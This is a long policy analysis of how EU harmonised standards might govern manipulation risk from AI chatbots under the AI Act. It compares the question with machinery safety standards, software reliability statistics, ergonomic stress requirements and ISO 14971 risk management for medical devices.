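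Researchers who worry that tests will be too easy disagree about whether numerical thresholds would solve the problem. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work" across so many uses. They propose that providers document their value judgements and that auditors be given the expertise to challenge them. Precise standards are also difficult to write for a technology as new as AI, and for non-physical harms such as discrimination, according to an article from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an international affairs think tank.

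A numerical threshold could also steer providers in the wrong direction. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examines systems that do well on a specified metric at the expense of the broader goal behind it, and warns that the consequences of choosing a technical metric may be less predictable for AI than in other sectors. A cap on false statements, for instance, could push providers towards misleading people with true ones.

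### The acceptable level is a political or judicial choice

Even if engineers found a reliable unit for manipulation, someone would still have to decide how much of it voters should put up with. A third group of critics thinks this decision belongs to legislators or judges, and that a committee of technical experts has no authority to make it.

In *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, Michael Veale, a legal scholar at University College London, goes through the Commission's proposal article by article to find value judgements that a standards committee would face. He asks whether the risks in Article 9 include risks to groups as well as individuals, who decides which groups count, and whether the provider must consult the people affected. He also asks whether stereotyping is a harm even if nobody loses a job or a loan because of it, and whether a system that is only 80 per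 cent confident in its output should display a red warning. A committee makes political choices if it answers these questions, and also if it leaves them to providers, because providers who follow its standard still receive the presumption of conformity. Veale writes that a committee that leaves them to providers is "not really placing a standard on the market at all".

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) compares the AI Act with the Commission's own rules on standardisation. A 2015 Commission handbook reserves political decisions, such as setting the maximum permissible exposure to a hazard, for the EU institutions. Legislators followed this rule for recreational boats by setting noise limits in decibels in the law itself, but in the AI Act they left the acceptable level of risk to standards bodies and providers. No agreed scale like the decibel exists for risks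 to fundamental rights, and the Institute expects people to contest any that researchers develop.

The institute also doubts that the consultants who assess draft standards for the Commission can fill the gap. Recruitment notices for these posts typically list a relevant degree or industry experience as requirements, not knowledge of human rights law. The institute suggests that the Commission write common specifications on fundamental rights, and that a new benchmarking body address the questions that JTC 21 avoids. The institute interviewed only a few experts and calls its research inconclusive.

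Committees do set safety limits. Engineers chose the 65-millimetre gap for cots, and few people would say they usurped Parliament's powers. The critics therefore need to explain why rights are different. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, accept that standards often set thresholds for physical safety, such as resistance to fire. But in their view, a threshold for unfairness would be a permitted level of discrimination, which the law does not recognise. A company could also declare its system "fair enough" and stop trying to improve it.

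Gornet and Maxwell use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders in the United States will reoffend, to show that the choice of metric can decide whether a system is judged fair. COMPAS penalised African Americans by one measure of fairness and treated them fairly by another. Some measures of fairness cannot be satisfied together, so a committee that puts one of them in a standard takes a side in a dispute about equality. Gornet and Maxwell would let standards define the available measures and how to calculate them, while regulators and judges would decide which measure matters in a given case and whether the result is good enough. They also worry that the public will take a CE marking as proof that a system respects fundamental rights.

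Three campaigning organisations took a similar position on the draft Act: EDRi (digital rights), ANEC (consumer representation in standardisation) and the European Disability Forum. In their joint paper, *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, they accept standards for technical performance, documentation and processes. They call fundamental rights "clearly beyond the expertise and remit" of the standards organisations, and ask legislators to settle the political and legal parts of Article 9 themselves. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre on the digital society, likewise warns that standards and conformity assessment under the Act could rely too heavily on private governance.

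These critics would accept much of what the defenders of process want to put into a standard, but they object to the standard's legal effect. They think a documented risk analysis may be useful evidence, but it should not oblige an authority to presume that the remaining interference with people's rights is acceptable.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, try to design a standard that respects this distinction. They reject letting standards bodies answer hard ethical questions themselves, because those bodies lack the legitimacy to do so. They also reject relying on whatever consensus standards bodies find in laws and international agreements, because there is none on many questions about AI, and committees may misread the consensus that does exist.

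The authors illustrate the second option with ISO 26000, the international standard on social responsibility. Its sponsors first planned a standard that companies could be certified against. An advisory group that included businesses, unions and environmental organisations recommended guidance only, and advised ISO to avoid matters "that can only be resolved through political processes". ISO agreed, and the final text cannot be used for certification. JTC 21 cannot do the same, because the AI Act needs standards that support a CE marking. A later standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, allows certification, but it leaves each organisation to set its own requirements for matters such as data quality.

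Laux and colleagues propose "ethical disclosure by default". A standard would prescribe a minimum set of tests, documents and public reports, without defining which results are acceptable. The provider would have to give this evidence on request to the organisations that use the system, the people it affects, civil society groups, regulators and courts. Those closest to the case would then decide what level of risk to accept. Laux and colleagues compare this to discrimination law, where a common set of statistics could help judges treat cases consistently while leaving each decision to them.

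The proposal would make it harder for the provider of a voter chatbot to hide an easy test. It would work less well if the campaign using the chatbot made the decision, since the campaign wants voters to be persuaded. The presumption of conformity is another difficulty. If the standard's Annex ZA covered all of Article 9, a provider's residual risk could be presumed acceptable just because the provider had disclosed it. The annex would have to exclude the judgement that the risk is acceptable, and the provider would then need to justify that judgement separately.

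### Ban, supervise and judge each case

Under the fourth view, authorities and courts would handle all manipulation by investigating after the event, as they already do for the worst cases under Article 5. Nobody would certify before sale that a system's risk of manipulation is acceptable.

Gornet and Maxwell make the central argument, which is that compliance with fundamental rights cannot be certified because violations are "too context-specific and require a judicial determination". A court usually has to balance one right against another based on the facts, and most of those facts do not exist before a product goes on sale. They value standards as a source of good practice and do not propose to abolish conformity assessment, but they would leave the final judgement about rights to regulators and judges.

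Manipulation fits this argument particularly well. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) adopt a definition with four conditions: the manipulator intends to use another person's decision-making, does so covertly, furthers their own ends, and exploits a vulnerability. A laboratory can observe what a chatbot writes to a simulated voter, but not why a campaign chose a particular message for a particular group or what the campaign concealed. An authority with investigative powers can demand the campaign's instructions and internal messages.

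Timing also favours supervision. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius observe that harm can build up without any single event serious enough to cross a threshold. They compare this to partner violence, where the law increasingly considers the pattern of a relationship as well as separate assaults. They are criticising the ban's harm requirement, but the point applies equally to a test before launch, which cannot show what months of conversation will do to a lonely user. Even Bisconti and Galisai, who defend certification, consider a single evaluation at launch insufficient.

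Case-by-case judgment can still follow rules. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius recommend legal tests based on what a reasonable person would accept, which they call "flexible red lines". Canada's federal privacy law, for example, allows companies to use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, and the Canadian regulator speaks of "no-go zones". An authority can apply such a test to a technique that legislators did not foresee, whereas a standards committee would have to revise its text. European consumer law already works in a similar way, in that no one has to certify an advertisement before it appears.

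The Ada Lovelace Institute even suggests that there may be a better way to govern AI without European standards, but does not say what it would be. Laux and colleagues also prefer decisions made in context, but want a standard to produce the evidence for those decisions.

Work by advocates of this approach also shows its weaknesses. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted that the manipulation bans in the 2021 draft "may have little practical impact". The bans required an intention to distort behaviour, which few companies would admit, and a seller could avoid the bans by offering a general system for customers to configure. Legislators later extended the bans to unintended effects, but still required significant harm. Voters who do not notice manipulation will not complain about it, and a ruling after the election cannot undo the effect on their votes.

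The records that process standards require would also help authorities investigate. If the provider kept no logs and ran no tests, investigators may be unable to reconstruct what the chatbot told thousands of voters in private conversations. Legislators could therefore keep the duty to test and document but drop the presumption that a well-documented risk is acceptable.

### Questions that divide the four views

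The disagreement comes down to six questions. Evidence can answer some of them better than others.

1. Have earlier standards protected people without numerical limits? Defenders of process need examples in which the procedure made products safer, and in which the makers did not already have a reliable measure of the hazard.

2. Do numerical limits protect people better? The case for thresholds weakens if manufacturers have met the limits in other laws while the harm continued.

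3. Can an assessor check the new AI standards? Bisconti and Galisai expect common templates and tests to make evidence comparable. Gornet expects a standard that largely repeats the law. The wording of the drafts should show which of them is closer to the truth.

4. Can researchers measure manipulation and deception well enough? A process standard depends on this almost as much as a threshold does, because the provider still has to test whether its precautions worked. Better measurement would not satisfy critics such as Gornet and Maxwell, who object to who sets the limit.

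5. Who answers for the value judgements? The Commission's control over which standards it cites gives an elected Parliament and the courts someone to hold responsible. Gornet and Maxwell doubt that this control is sufficient, partly because the Commission lacks the staff to examine every standard thoroughly.

6. Does supervision do better? If authorities seldom discover manipulation or take years to prove it, even an imperfect assessment before sale may prevent harm that they would miss. If they can act quickly and obtain good evidence, there is less reason to accept a certificate that rests on the provider's own judgement.

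## Machinery: numbers for hardware, procedures for software and people

Certification of a machine's mechanical and electrical parts often depends on numerical limits for measurable properties such as speed, force and stopping time. For software, the standards prescribe working methods instead, because nobody can run a test long enough to confirm the failure rates required for safety. Since 1989, machinery law has also required manufacturers to reduce operators' psychological stress, without setting any limit for it.

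### Three laws with few numbers

The European Union's first machinery directive, 89/392/EEC, followed the New Approach and left technical detail to harmonised standards. The directive was consolidated in 1998, and Directive 2006/42/EC replaced it in December 2009. The new directive made no radical changes, according to the European Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (2024), a non-binding commentary for manufacturers, notified bodies and inspectors. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) will replace Directive 2006/42/EC from 20 January 2027.

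All three laws mostly state the results they require in words. Under the regulation, a machine must be stable enough not to overturn, and its guards must be placed at "an adequate distance from the danger zone". The few numbers mainly sort machines into categories. Hand-fed metal presses, for example, face a stricter assessment procedure if their moving parts can travel more than 6 millimetres and move faster than 30 millimetres a second. Like the computing threshold for general-purpose AI models, these figures determine which rules apply, and a press may be safe or dangerous whether or not it exceeds them.

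The regulation also requires manufacturers to come as close as possible to any objective that the state of the art does not allow them to meet. Manufacturers who want a definite target have to look for it in the standards.

### Type A, B and C standards

Machinery standards come in three types. Type A standards set out basic concepts and design principles for all machines. Type B standards deal with one aspect of safety, or one kind of safeguard, across many machines. Type C standards cover one category of machine, such as mechanical presses or combine harvesters, and take precedence where they differ from type A or B standards.

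A press that a worker loads by hand needs all three. To assess its risks under EN ISO 12100, a type A standard, the manufacturer defines the press's intended use and foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards, estimates how severe and probable each injury is, and decides which risks need reducing. Design changes come before guards, and guards before warnings, as under Article 9 of the AI Act. The manufacturer then repeats the assessment, since a new guard may create a new hazard.

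EN ISO 13855, a type B standard, contains a formula for positioning a light curtain. A light curtain is a row of beams that stops the press when a hand breaks them. The formula assumes a hand approaches at up to 2 metres a second. If the curtain and the press together take a tenth of a second to react and stop, the curtain must be at least 200 millimetres from the danger, and further if its beams are too widely spaced to detect a finger. The type C standard for presses specifies which safeguards this kind of press needs.

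The three types differ in legal effect. According to the European Commission, a type A standard provides an essential framework but does not give a presumption of conformity on its own. For example, a manufacturer who applies EN ISO 12100 has carried out the risk assessment as the law requires, but has not shown that the resulting safeguards are good enough. A type B standard gives a presumption for the requirements it covers if a type C standard or the manufacturer's own risk assessment shows that the type B standard's solution is adequate for the machine. A type C standard gives a presumption for the requirements it covers if the manufacturer has checked that the standard's scope and hazards match the machine.

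For machinery, the Commission does not accept a sound method of assessing risk as sufficient evidence that the residual risk is acceptable. A general standard on AI risk management, such as the one JTC 21 is writing, has much in common with a type A standard. The AI Act differs in that Article 9 makes the risk management system itself a requirement for high-risk systems, so a general standard might justify a presumption that the provider of a voter chatbot has such a system. Under the machinery precedent, that presumption would not cover whether the chatbot's residual risk is acceptable.

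A cited standard also indicates the level of safety that buyers and inspectors can expect at the time. A manufacturer who prefers another solution must show that it is at least as safe. With the light curtain, an engineer can do this by measuring how quickly a different device stops the press. If a standard prescribed only steps and records, the manufacturer would have no level of safety to compare the alternative with.

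### Failure rates for hardware

The light curtain protects no one if the control system does not respond to its signal. EN ISO 13849-1, a type B standard, therefore grades safety functions by how reliably they work. Its five performance levels, from a to e, each cover a range of dangerous failure rates per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to protect anyone, such as a switch sticking and keeping the motor running.

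The manufacturer chooses the required level by asking whether the injury could be serious, whether the worker is exposed often or for long periods, and whether the worker would have little chance of avoiding the danger. If all three answers are yes, as is likely for a hand-fed press, the required level is e. Type C standards often specify the level for a particular safety function, which leaves the manufacturer less to decide.

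Running the finished press to measure its failure rate is not a practical way to demonstrate these levels. Suppose that dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a run with no dangerous failures, long enough that a machine failing at rate λ would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives T = −ln(0.05)/λ, or about 3/λ. Level e requires a rate below 1 in 10 million hours, so the test would take about 30 million hours, or some 3,400 years.

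| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running needed to show the upper limit with 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 hours (3.4 years) |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 1 million hours (114 years) |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 3 million hours (340 years) |
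| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |

Demonstrating level e would still take 34 years with a hundred presses running at once, and a single dangerous failure would lengthen the test.

Hardware engineers avoid this problem by testing the parts. Suppose the supplier's tests show that a tenth of its contactors, the heavy-duty switches that cut power to the motor, have failed dangerously after 1.3 million operations. A press that uses its contactor once a minute for 16 hours a day, 240 days a year, operates it 230,400 times a year. The standard's formula divides 1.3 million by a tenth of that annual number, which gives a mean time to dangerous failure of about 56 years, or roughly 2 dangerous failures per million hours. The manufacturer must replace the contactor after about five and a half years, before wear makes the estimate too optimistic.

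One such contactor is not reliable enough for level e. The manufacturer can fit two, so that either can stop the press, and add a circuit that detects when one has failed. The calculated failure rate then falls steeply, as long as the same event doesn't disable both. To guard against that, the design must score at least 65 points out of 100 on a checklist of precautions, such as keeping the two channels' cables apart and protecting them from electrical interference. A committee chose the points by judgement, so even the calculated failure rate depends partly on expert opinion.

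### Why software gets procedures instead

This method does not work for software. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991) that a program does not wear out. Its faults are design errors, present from the start, that cause a failure when a particular input triggers them. Two identical contactors seldom stick at the same moment, but two identical programs will make the same mistake on the same input, so a second copy does not protect against it.

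Some engineers hoped to restore the benefit of duplication by having separate teams write different programs for the same task. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, consider three programs that run once a second and vote on each output, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error per run. If the errors are independent, the chance that the majority goes wrong during an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If the errors are not independent, that chance could be as high as about 1 in 100. To find out how independent the errors are, engineers would have to measure how often the programs fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

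*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) adds that using separately written programs had improved reliability somewhat in experiments, but much less than if the programs failed independently, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Software also lacks the safety margins of mechanical design. An engineer who has hung two tonnes from a hook can be more confident about hanging one, but a program may handle a heavy workload and still fail on an unusual combination of ordinary inputs.

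Finding and fixing errors brings diminishing returns, because the errors that cause frequent failures are found first. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new fault, so the test should in principle start again.

The two researchers reach much the same conclusion about testing with a different statistical argument. If a program has run for a given time without failing, and the observer has no other evidence, there is an even chance that it will run for at least as long again. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first see the program run that long without failing. A shorter test is enough only if the observer already has strong grounds for confidence.

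Even a development process with a perfect record may not provide those grounds. Littlewood and Strigini give another formula to show this. If a method has produced n successful products in n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the expected probability that the next product will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, that is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next product will not succeed. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that someone has established that the old ones succeeded. For most software methods, they found little quantitative evidence of success.

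EN ISO 13849-1 therefore leaves software out of the failure-rate calculation. For software built into a safety device, it requires a written specification, a modular design, tests against the specification and checks after every change. From level c upwards, it adds measures such as code reviews, version control and more extensive testing. At level e, it generally refers manufacturers to IEC 61508-3, a stricter standard for safety-related software. Littlewood and Strigini note that aviation regulators likewise excluded software faults from their requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. IEC 61508 does recommend statistical testing, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

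Defenders of process standards can therefore cite machinery, where manufacturers have for decades had a presumption of conformity for safety software whose failure rate nobody has measured. This shows only that EU law tolerates such a presumption, not that the prescribed methods deliver the reliability implied by the label "level e". Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no way of confirming such reliability existed for complex software.

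Safety software for machines is also easier to check than a chatbot because its task is usually small and easy to specify, such as stopping the press if a hand breaks the beam. Butler and Finelli assume throughout that each output is either correct or incorrect by the program's specification. Reviewers can compare the code with that specification, and a tester who breaks the beam can see whether the press stops. Engineers have become much better since 1993 at proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. However, no one has written a specification that separates manipulating a voter from persuading one, so neither reviewers nor engineers writing proofs have anything definite to check a chatbot against.

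Test length is much less of an obstacle for chatbots than for presses. By the same calculation, about 3,000 test conversations without any manipulation would show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000 is manipulative. Computers simulating voters could produce that many in a day. The result would be valid only if the simulated conversations resembled real ones and the assessor recognised every instance of manipulation. The argument that led machinery standards to prescribe methods for software therefore does not rule out a numerical limit for chatbots, where the difficulty is deciding what to count.

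### Machines that learn

The 2023 regulation extends the rules on control systems to machines whose behaviour evolves after sale. Such a machine must not act outside its "defined task and movement space". Its software-based safety system must keep records of safety-related decisions for a year, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. A manufacturer can meet the first requirement without predicting everything a robot will learn, by using hardware or simple software to stop it at a fixed boundary, which an inspector can test. A chatbot has no movement space, and even if its provider blocks it from discussing certain topics, it can still manipulate people when discussing others.

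The European Union also chose a more cautious procedure for new kinds of machine than for most high-risk AI. It lists a category of machinery for compulsory third-party assessment if the category has a serious inherent risk and, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. The list includes safety components that rely on self-evolving machine learning. Manufacturers of dangerous machines on a second list, such as hand-fed presses and portable chainsaws, may use internal control only if they have followed standards specific to that category of machine that cover all the relevant requirements.

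Under the AI Act, the provider of a voter chatbot uses internal control even if no standard exists and no one knows how to assess the risk. Under machinery law's criteria, both facts would be reasons to require a notified body if legislators considered the risk to voters serious. A notified body would have no better unit for measuring manipulation than the provider, but it would have no stake in selling the chatbot.

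The Commission must write AI requirements for machinery, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers will be able to rely on standards cited under the AI Act for a presumption of conformity with these requirements. In principle, they will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks. Weak AI standards could therefore also weaken the presumption for industrial robots.

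### Psychological stress

Machinery law already covers one harm to the mind. The 1989 directive required manufacturers to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and psychological stress to the minimum possible, taking ergonomic principles into account. Ergonomics is the study of how people interact with machines and other parts of a system, and of how to design work to suit them. The 2006 directive kept the requirement and listed five factors to consider:

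- differences in operators' size, strength and stamina
- room for the operator's body to move
- a work rate that the machine does not dictate
- no monitoring that demands long concentration
- controls and displays suited to the people who will use them.

The European Commission separates these factors, which the designer controls, from their effects on the operator. Poor design can cause stress, which can lead to illness or make accidents more likely. The designer can therefore address the causes without measuring anyone's state of mind. For example, a machine that lets operators set their own pace removes a known source of stress.

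CEN's ergonomics committee has written harmonised standards to support the requirement, and they are most precise about the operator's body. EN 1005-2, on lifting and carrying, starts from a reference weight, normally 25 kilograms for professional users, and reduces it for awkward or frequent lifts. EN 1005-4 classifies working postures partly by the angle at which the operator bends. EN ISO 14738 derives the dimensions of a workstation from human body measurements.

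The standards are less exact when they deal with operators' mental work. EN 614-2 gives principles and a procedure for designing operators' tasks. Designers should avoid overloading or underloading operators, avoid needless repetition and give operators suitable freedom over the pace and order of their work. EN 894-1 gives principles for displays and controls, such as that they should match users' expectations and tolerate mistakes. EN ISO 10075 deals with mental workload in general. Its third part describes the qualities a good instrument for measuring workload should have, such as reliability and validity, but does not set a maximum workload.

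The new regulation strengthens the requirement. Manufacturers must eliminate stress or reduce it to the minimum possible, and protection around moving parts must take account of the psychological stress of working close to a machine. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must respond to people appropriately and communicate what it is going to do, and why, in a way operators understand. This rule is the closest machinery law comes to prohibiting deception, because a robot that misled operators about its next movement would probably breach it.

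CEN and CENELEC now have to turn these words into standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Signed, sealed, delivered*, the Commission's request covers the ergonomics of psychological stress and cognitive workload, which the European Trade Union Confederation welcomed. The request suggests that the standards on this subject still need work more than thirty years after the first directive.

There is little public evidence that inspectors enforce the psychological part of the requirement. The European Commission's example of an EU-wide ban under the 2006 directive concerns a purely physical danger. In 2012 it required member states to prohibit flail-type cutting attachments for hand-held brush cutters, whose linked metal parts can break off and fly out. The member states' regular reports on machinery may not reveal much about stress either. They must include data on damage to health, but many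 of the sources the regulation lists, such as the EU's statistics on accidents at work, record accidents and injuries. *Ergonomics, Human Factors and Machinery*, from the federation of European ergonomics societies (FEES), also describes a template for collecting data on machinery-related accidents. An operator who sleeps badly after years of watching a screen for faults is unlikely to appear in accident statistics.

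The ergonomics requirement weakens the claim that EU product law has no place for psychological harm. It has no unit or limit, and most manufacturers assess their own compliance with it, yet the machine still carries a CE marking. A standard for chatbots could similarly prohibit design features known to impair people's judgement, instead of setting an acceptable amount of manipulation. For example, it might forbid a voter chatbot to invent deadlines or conceal which party is paying for it, and an assessor could check both.

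It is, however, a weak precedent for certifying that a chatbot does not manipulate people. Stress is an unwanted by-product of a machine, and an employer who buys a less tiring press may get better work from its staff. A campaign that buys a voter chatbot wants it to change people's minds, so the provider has a commercial reason to keep the features that work best, including manipulative ones. Machine operators usually know that they are exhausted and can complain to their employer, their union or a labour inspector. National rules on health at work protect them even if the manufacturer misjudged the stress. A manipulated voter may notice nothing, and has no employer or union to take up a complaint.

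## Medical devices: the manufacturer judges the risk and a third party checks

Medical-device law attaches a presumption of conformity to a general risk management standard, ISO 14971, whereas a machine manufacturer gets no such presumption from a general risk assessment standard alone. This makes ISO 14971 the closest precedent for prEN 18228, the AI risk management standard that JTC 21 is writing. Manufacturers of products from wound dressings to pacemakers use ISO 14971 to identify, judge and reduce risks. It leaves them to decide how much risk is acceptable, a freedom the Commission objected to in 2010. The presumption now covers the manufacturer's procedure but not its decision that a particular device's risks are acceptable. Outsiders check that decision by other means, most of which an AI provider under internal control would not face.

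### The steps of ISO 14971

ISO 14971 grew out of a European standard that covered only risk analysis. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) extended it to the whole life of a device in 2000 and published the third and current edition in 2019. Van Vroonhoven (2022), who works for the manufacturer Philips, explains each step in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*.

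When a pump delivers morphine into a patient's vein, the morphine is a hazard, which means a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation arises when the hazard can reach someone, for example when a nurse has typed 10 instead of 1.0 and the pump is delivering ten times the prescribed dose. The harm is the injury that may follow. For instance, the patient may stop breathing. One hazard can lead to several hazardous situations, and each of those to harms of different severity, so the manufacturer has to assess them separately.

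Before the analysis begins, senior managers set a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. The manufacturer turns the policy into criteria for the pump and records them in a plan. It then describes the pump's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Next, it works out which sequences of events could lead to a hazardous situation, when the pump works normally and when it has a fault.

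The manufacturer then estimates the risk, which combines severity with probability, as in the AI Act. It may calculate the probability of harm as P = P₁ × P₂, where P₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs and P₂ is the probability that it then causes the harm. Suppose the tenfold overdose happens once in 100,000 uses and one such overdose in ten is fatal. The probability of death is then one in a million per use. If hospitals use these pumps ten million times a year, about ten patients a year will die. The manufacturer must also estimate milder harms, because a frequent minor injury can be a greater risk than a rare death.

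In the evaluation, the manufacturer compares each estimate with its criteria. Many manufacturers use a chart of severity against probability, divided into zones for negligible risks, risks that need further investigation and unacceptable risks. Van Vroonhoven warns that a chart alone is not a set of criteria, which must also take account of the law, relevant standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of the people affected.

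If a risk is too high, the manufacturer must control it, in the same order of preference as for machinery. For example, it could design a pump that cannot deliver more than a safe dose. If that is not possible, it could add an alarm, and it would rely on warnings and training last. The manufacturer then checks that each measure works and has not created a new risk, such as an alarm that sounds so often that nurses switch it off. If the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is still too high and reducing it further is impracticable, the manufacturer may weigh it against the medical benefit. If the benefit does not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer must redesign the device, narrow its use or abandon it.

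Even if each risk is acceptable, many small ones together may not be. The manufacturer must therefore judge the overall residual risk, and since 2019 it must do so in relation to the device's benefits. It might compare the pump with similar ones on the market, or ask experts who know how hospitals use them. Before the launch, it reviews whether it has carried out its plan, and afterwards it collects information that might change any of these conclusions.

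### Who sets the acceptable level

ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the current edition of the standard, requires manufacturers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but sets no acceptable levels of risk. The 2007 edition said that the decision "is left to the manufacturer". Two manufacturers could both follow the standard even if one accepted a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal overdose and the other rejected it.

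ISO 14971 can work this way because it covers thousands of different devices. A risk that is tolerable in a pump for cancer patients may be intolerable in a thermometer. More specific standards set many limits, such as those for electrical safety, and the manufacturer's own criteria matter most where no limit exists.

The definition of harm would need to change before anyone could use the standard for manipulation. The 2007 edition referred to "physical injury", and the 2019 edition dropped the word "physical", which makes it easier to count psychological injury as harm. But harm still means injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment, and a chatbot that manipulates a voter into changing their vote causes none of these.

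### Seven differences between the standard and the law

In October 2010 a regular international review confirmed ISO 14971 by a large majority. The next month the Commission objected to several harmonised standards for medical devices, including the European version of ISO 14971. CEN rewrote the annexes that compare the standard's requirements with the three medical-device directives then in force, but left the requirements unchanged. It reissued the standard in July 2012.

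The new annexes greatly reduced what a manufacturer could claim. Annex ZA of CEN's *Medical devices* (2012) states that following the standard does not by itself fully satisfy any of the essential requirements. For instance, the standard does not directly cover the first requirement, that a device must be safe for patients, because it contains no rules on design or manufacture. It only helps the manufacturer produce the information needed to show that the device is safe. The annex adds that, in the authorities' experience, manufacturers who use the standard comply better with the law, but it gives no figures.

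The annex then lists seven "content deviations", where the standard departs from the law or could seem to. The first is that the standard let a manufacturer disregard negligible risks, whereas the directive required it to reduce every risk as far as possible and weigh all of them together against the benefit. Under the directive, the pump's manufacturer had to include mild skin irritation in that weighing, even though it was trivial compared with an overdose.

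The second deviation is about the manufacturer's freedom to set the threshold of acceptability. The standard seemed to let manufacturers leave a risk below the threshold as it was and omit it from the overall balance. Under the directive, they had to reduce all risks and weigh them against the benefit, whether or not they considered the risks acceptable. CEN concluded that manufacturers could not apply their own criteria until they had done both.

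The third deviation concerns cost. An annex to the standard discussed reducing risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows for cost. The directive required reducing them "as far as possible", which the Commission read as excluding economic considerations. On that reading, a manufacturer could not use price as a reason to omit a second sensor that would make the pump safer.

The remaining deviations also limited the manufacturer's discretion:

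- It had to carry out a benefit-risk analysis in every case, for individual risks and for the device as a whole.
- It had to use every type of control that would improve safety, even if the first had already brought the risk down to its chosen level.
- Its safe design had to include safe construction.
- It could not count information given to users as a further reduction of the risk.

Manufacturers and notified bodies objected that "as far as possible" sets no point at which they can stop reducing risk. Together they wrote the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014). They argued that a strict reading could make devices unaffordable for some patients, and pointed to a recital of the 1993 directive that mentions "technical and economical considerations".

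In their paper, the auditors and manufacturers proposed treating a risk as acceptable if death or a serious deterioration in health was unlikely. Otherwise, the manufacturer could reduce the risk to an end point taken from a harmonised standard for that type of device. If there was none, it could use other recognised standards, and then historical data, the best medical practice and the state of the art. It could also stop when further measures no longer improved safety. Contrary to the annex, they proposed counting instructions that help users avoid a danger as risk reduction. The Commission did not accept the paper.

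A similar dispute could arise over AI, because Article 9 of the AI Act also requires both risk reduction and an acceptable residual risk. If a standard let the provider of a voter chatbot stop reducing risks once it had met its own criteria, the standard would be open to the same objection that the Commission made to ISO 14971.

### What the 2021 annex covers

Regulation (EU) 2017/745, which replaced two of the three directives, settled much of the argument by changing the law. It defines reducing a risk "as far as possible" as reducing it as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio, so a manufacturer need not add a safety feature that would make the pump useless in an emergency. The definition still does not mention cost. The regulation also recognises safety information as a form of risk control. Van Vroonhoven concludes that no content deviations remain, and that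 it is more accurate to say legislators aligned the law with the standard than the reverse.

CEN published new annexes in December 2021 as amendment A11 to the 2019 edition. The Commission cited the amended standard in May 2022 by adding it to the list in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2021). Since then, manufacturers who follow the standard have had a presumption of conformity under the regulation, but only as far as Annex ZA allows.

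For most steps, including identifying hazards, estimating risks and controlling them, Annex ZA of CEN's *Medical devices* (2021) limits the coverage to the process requirements. It adds, "Device-specific execution of the process is not covered." An authority must therefore presume that the pump's manufacturer has a proper procedure for estimating the risk of an overdose, but need not presume that the estimate is right or that ten deaths a year are acceptable.

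The regulation's first general requirement is that a device be safe and effective, with risks that are acceptable when weighed against its benefits. The annex's table omits this requirement, which means the standard does not address it. The annex also sets a condition that the manufacturer's policy must ensure its criteria for acceptable risk comply with the regulation. It lists 17 of the regulation's 23 general requirements, including the first, that the policy must respect. The manufacturer still writes the criteria, but following the standard does not make a lax policy lawful.

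For medical devices, the EU therefore already separates the presumption that a manufacturer's procedure complies with the law from the judgement that a risk is acceptable. Laux and colleagues' disclosure standard for AI would require the same separation.

### What else supports the manufacturer's judgement

The manufacturer has to justify that judgement by other means, most importantly a clinical evaluation, which uses clinical data to show that the device works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The data may come from published research, an equivalent device or the manufacturer's own trials. The regulation normally requires such trials for implants and other devices in the highest risk class. The manufacturer also proposes and justifies how much evidence is enough, because the regulation does not set an amount. But doctors have established ways of measuring pain, infection and death,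 and the pump's results can be compared with those of older pumps.

The benefit-risk assessment has no common unit either, since no scale converts an hour of pain relief into a fraction of a death. This is easier to accept for medical devices because the benefit and the risk usually fall on the same patient, who can discuss them with a doctor. With a voter chatbot, the campaign gets most of the benefit, while the voters bear the risk of manipulation.

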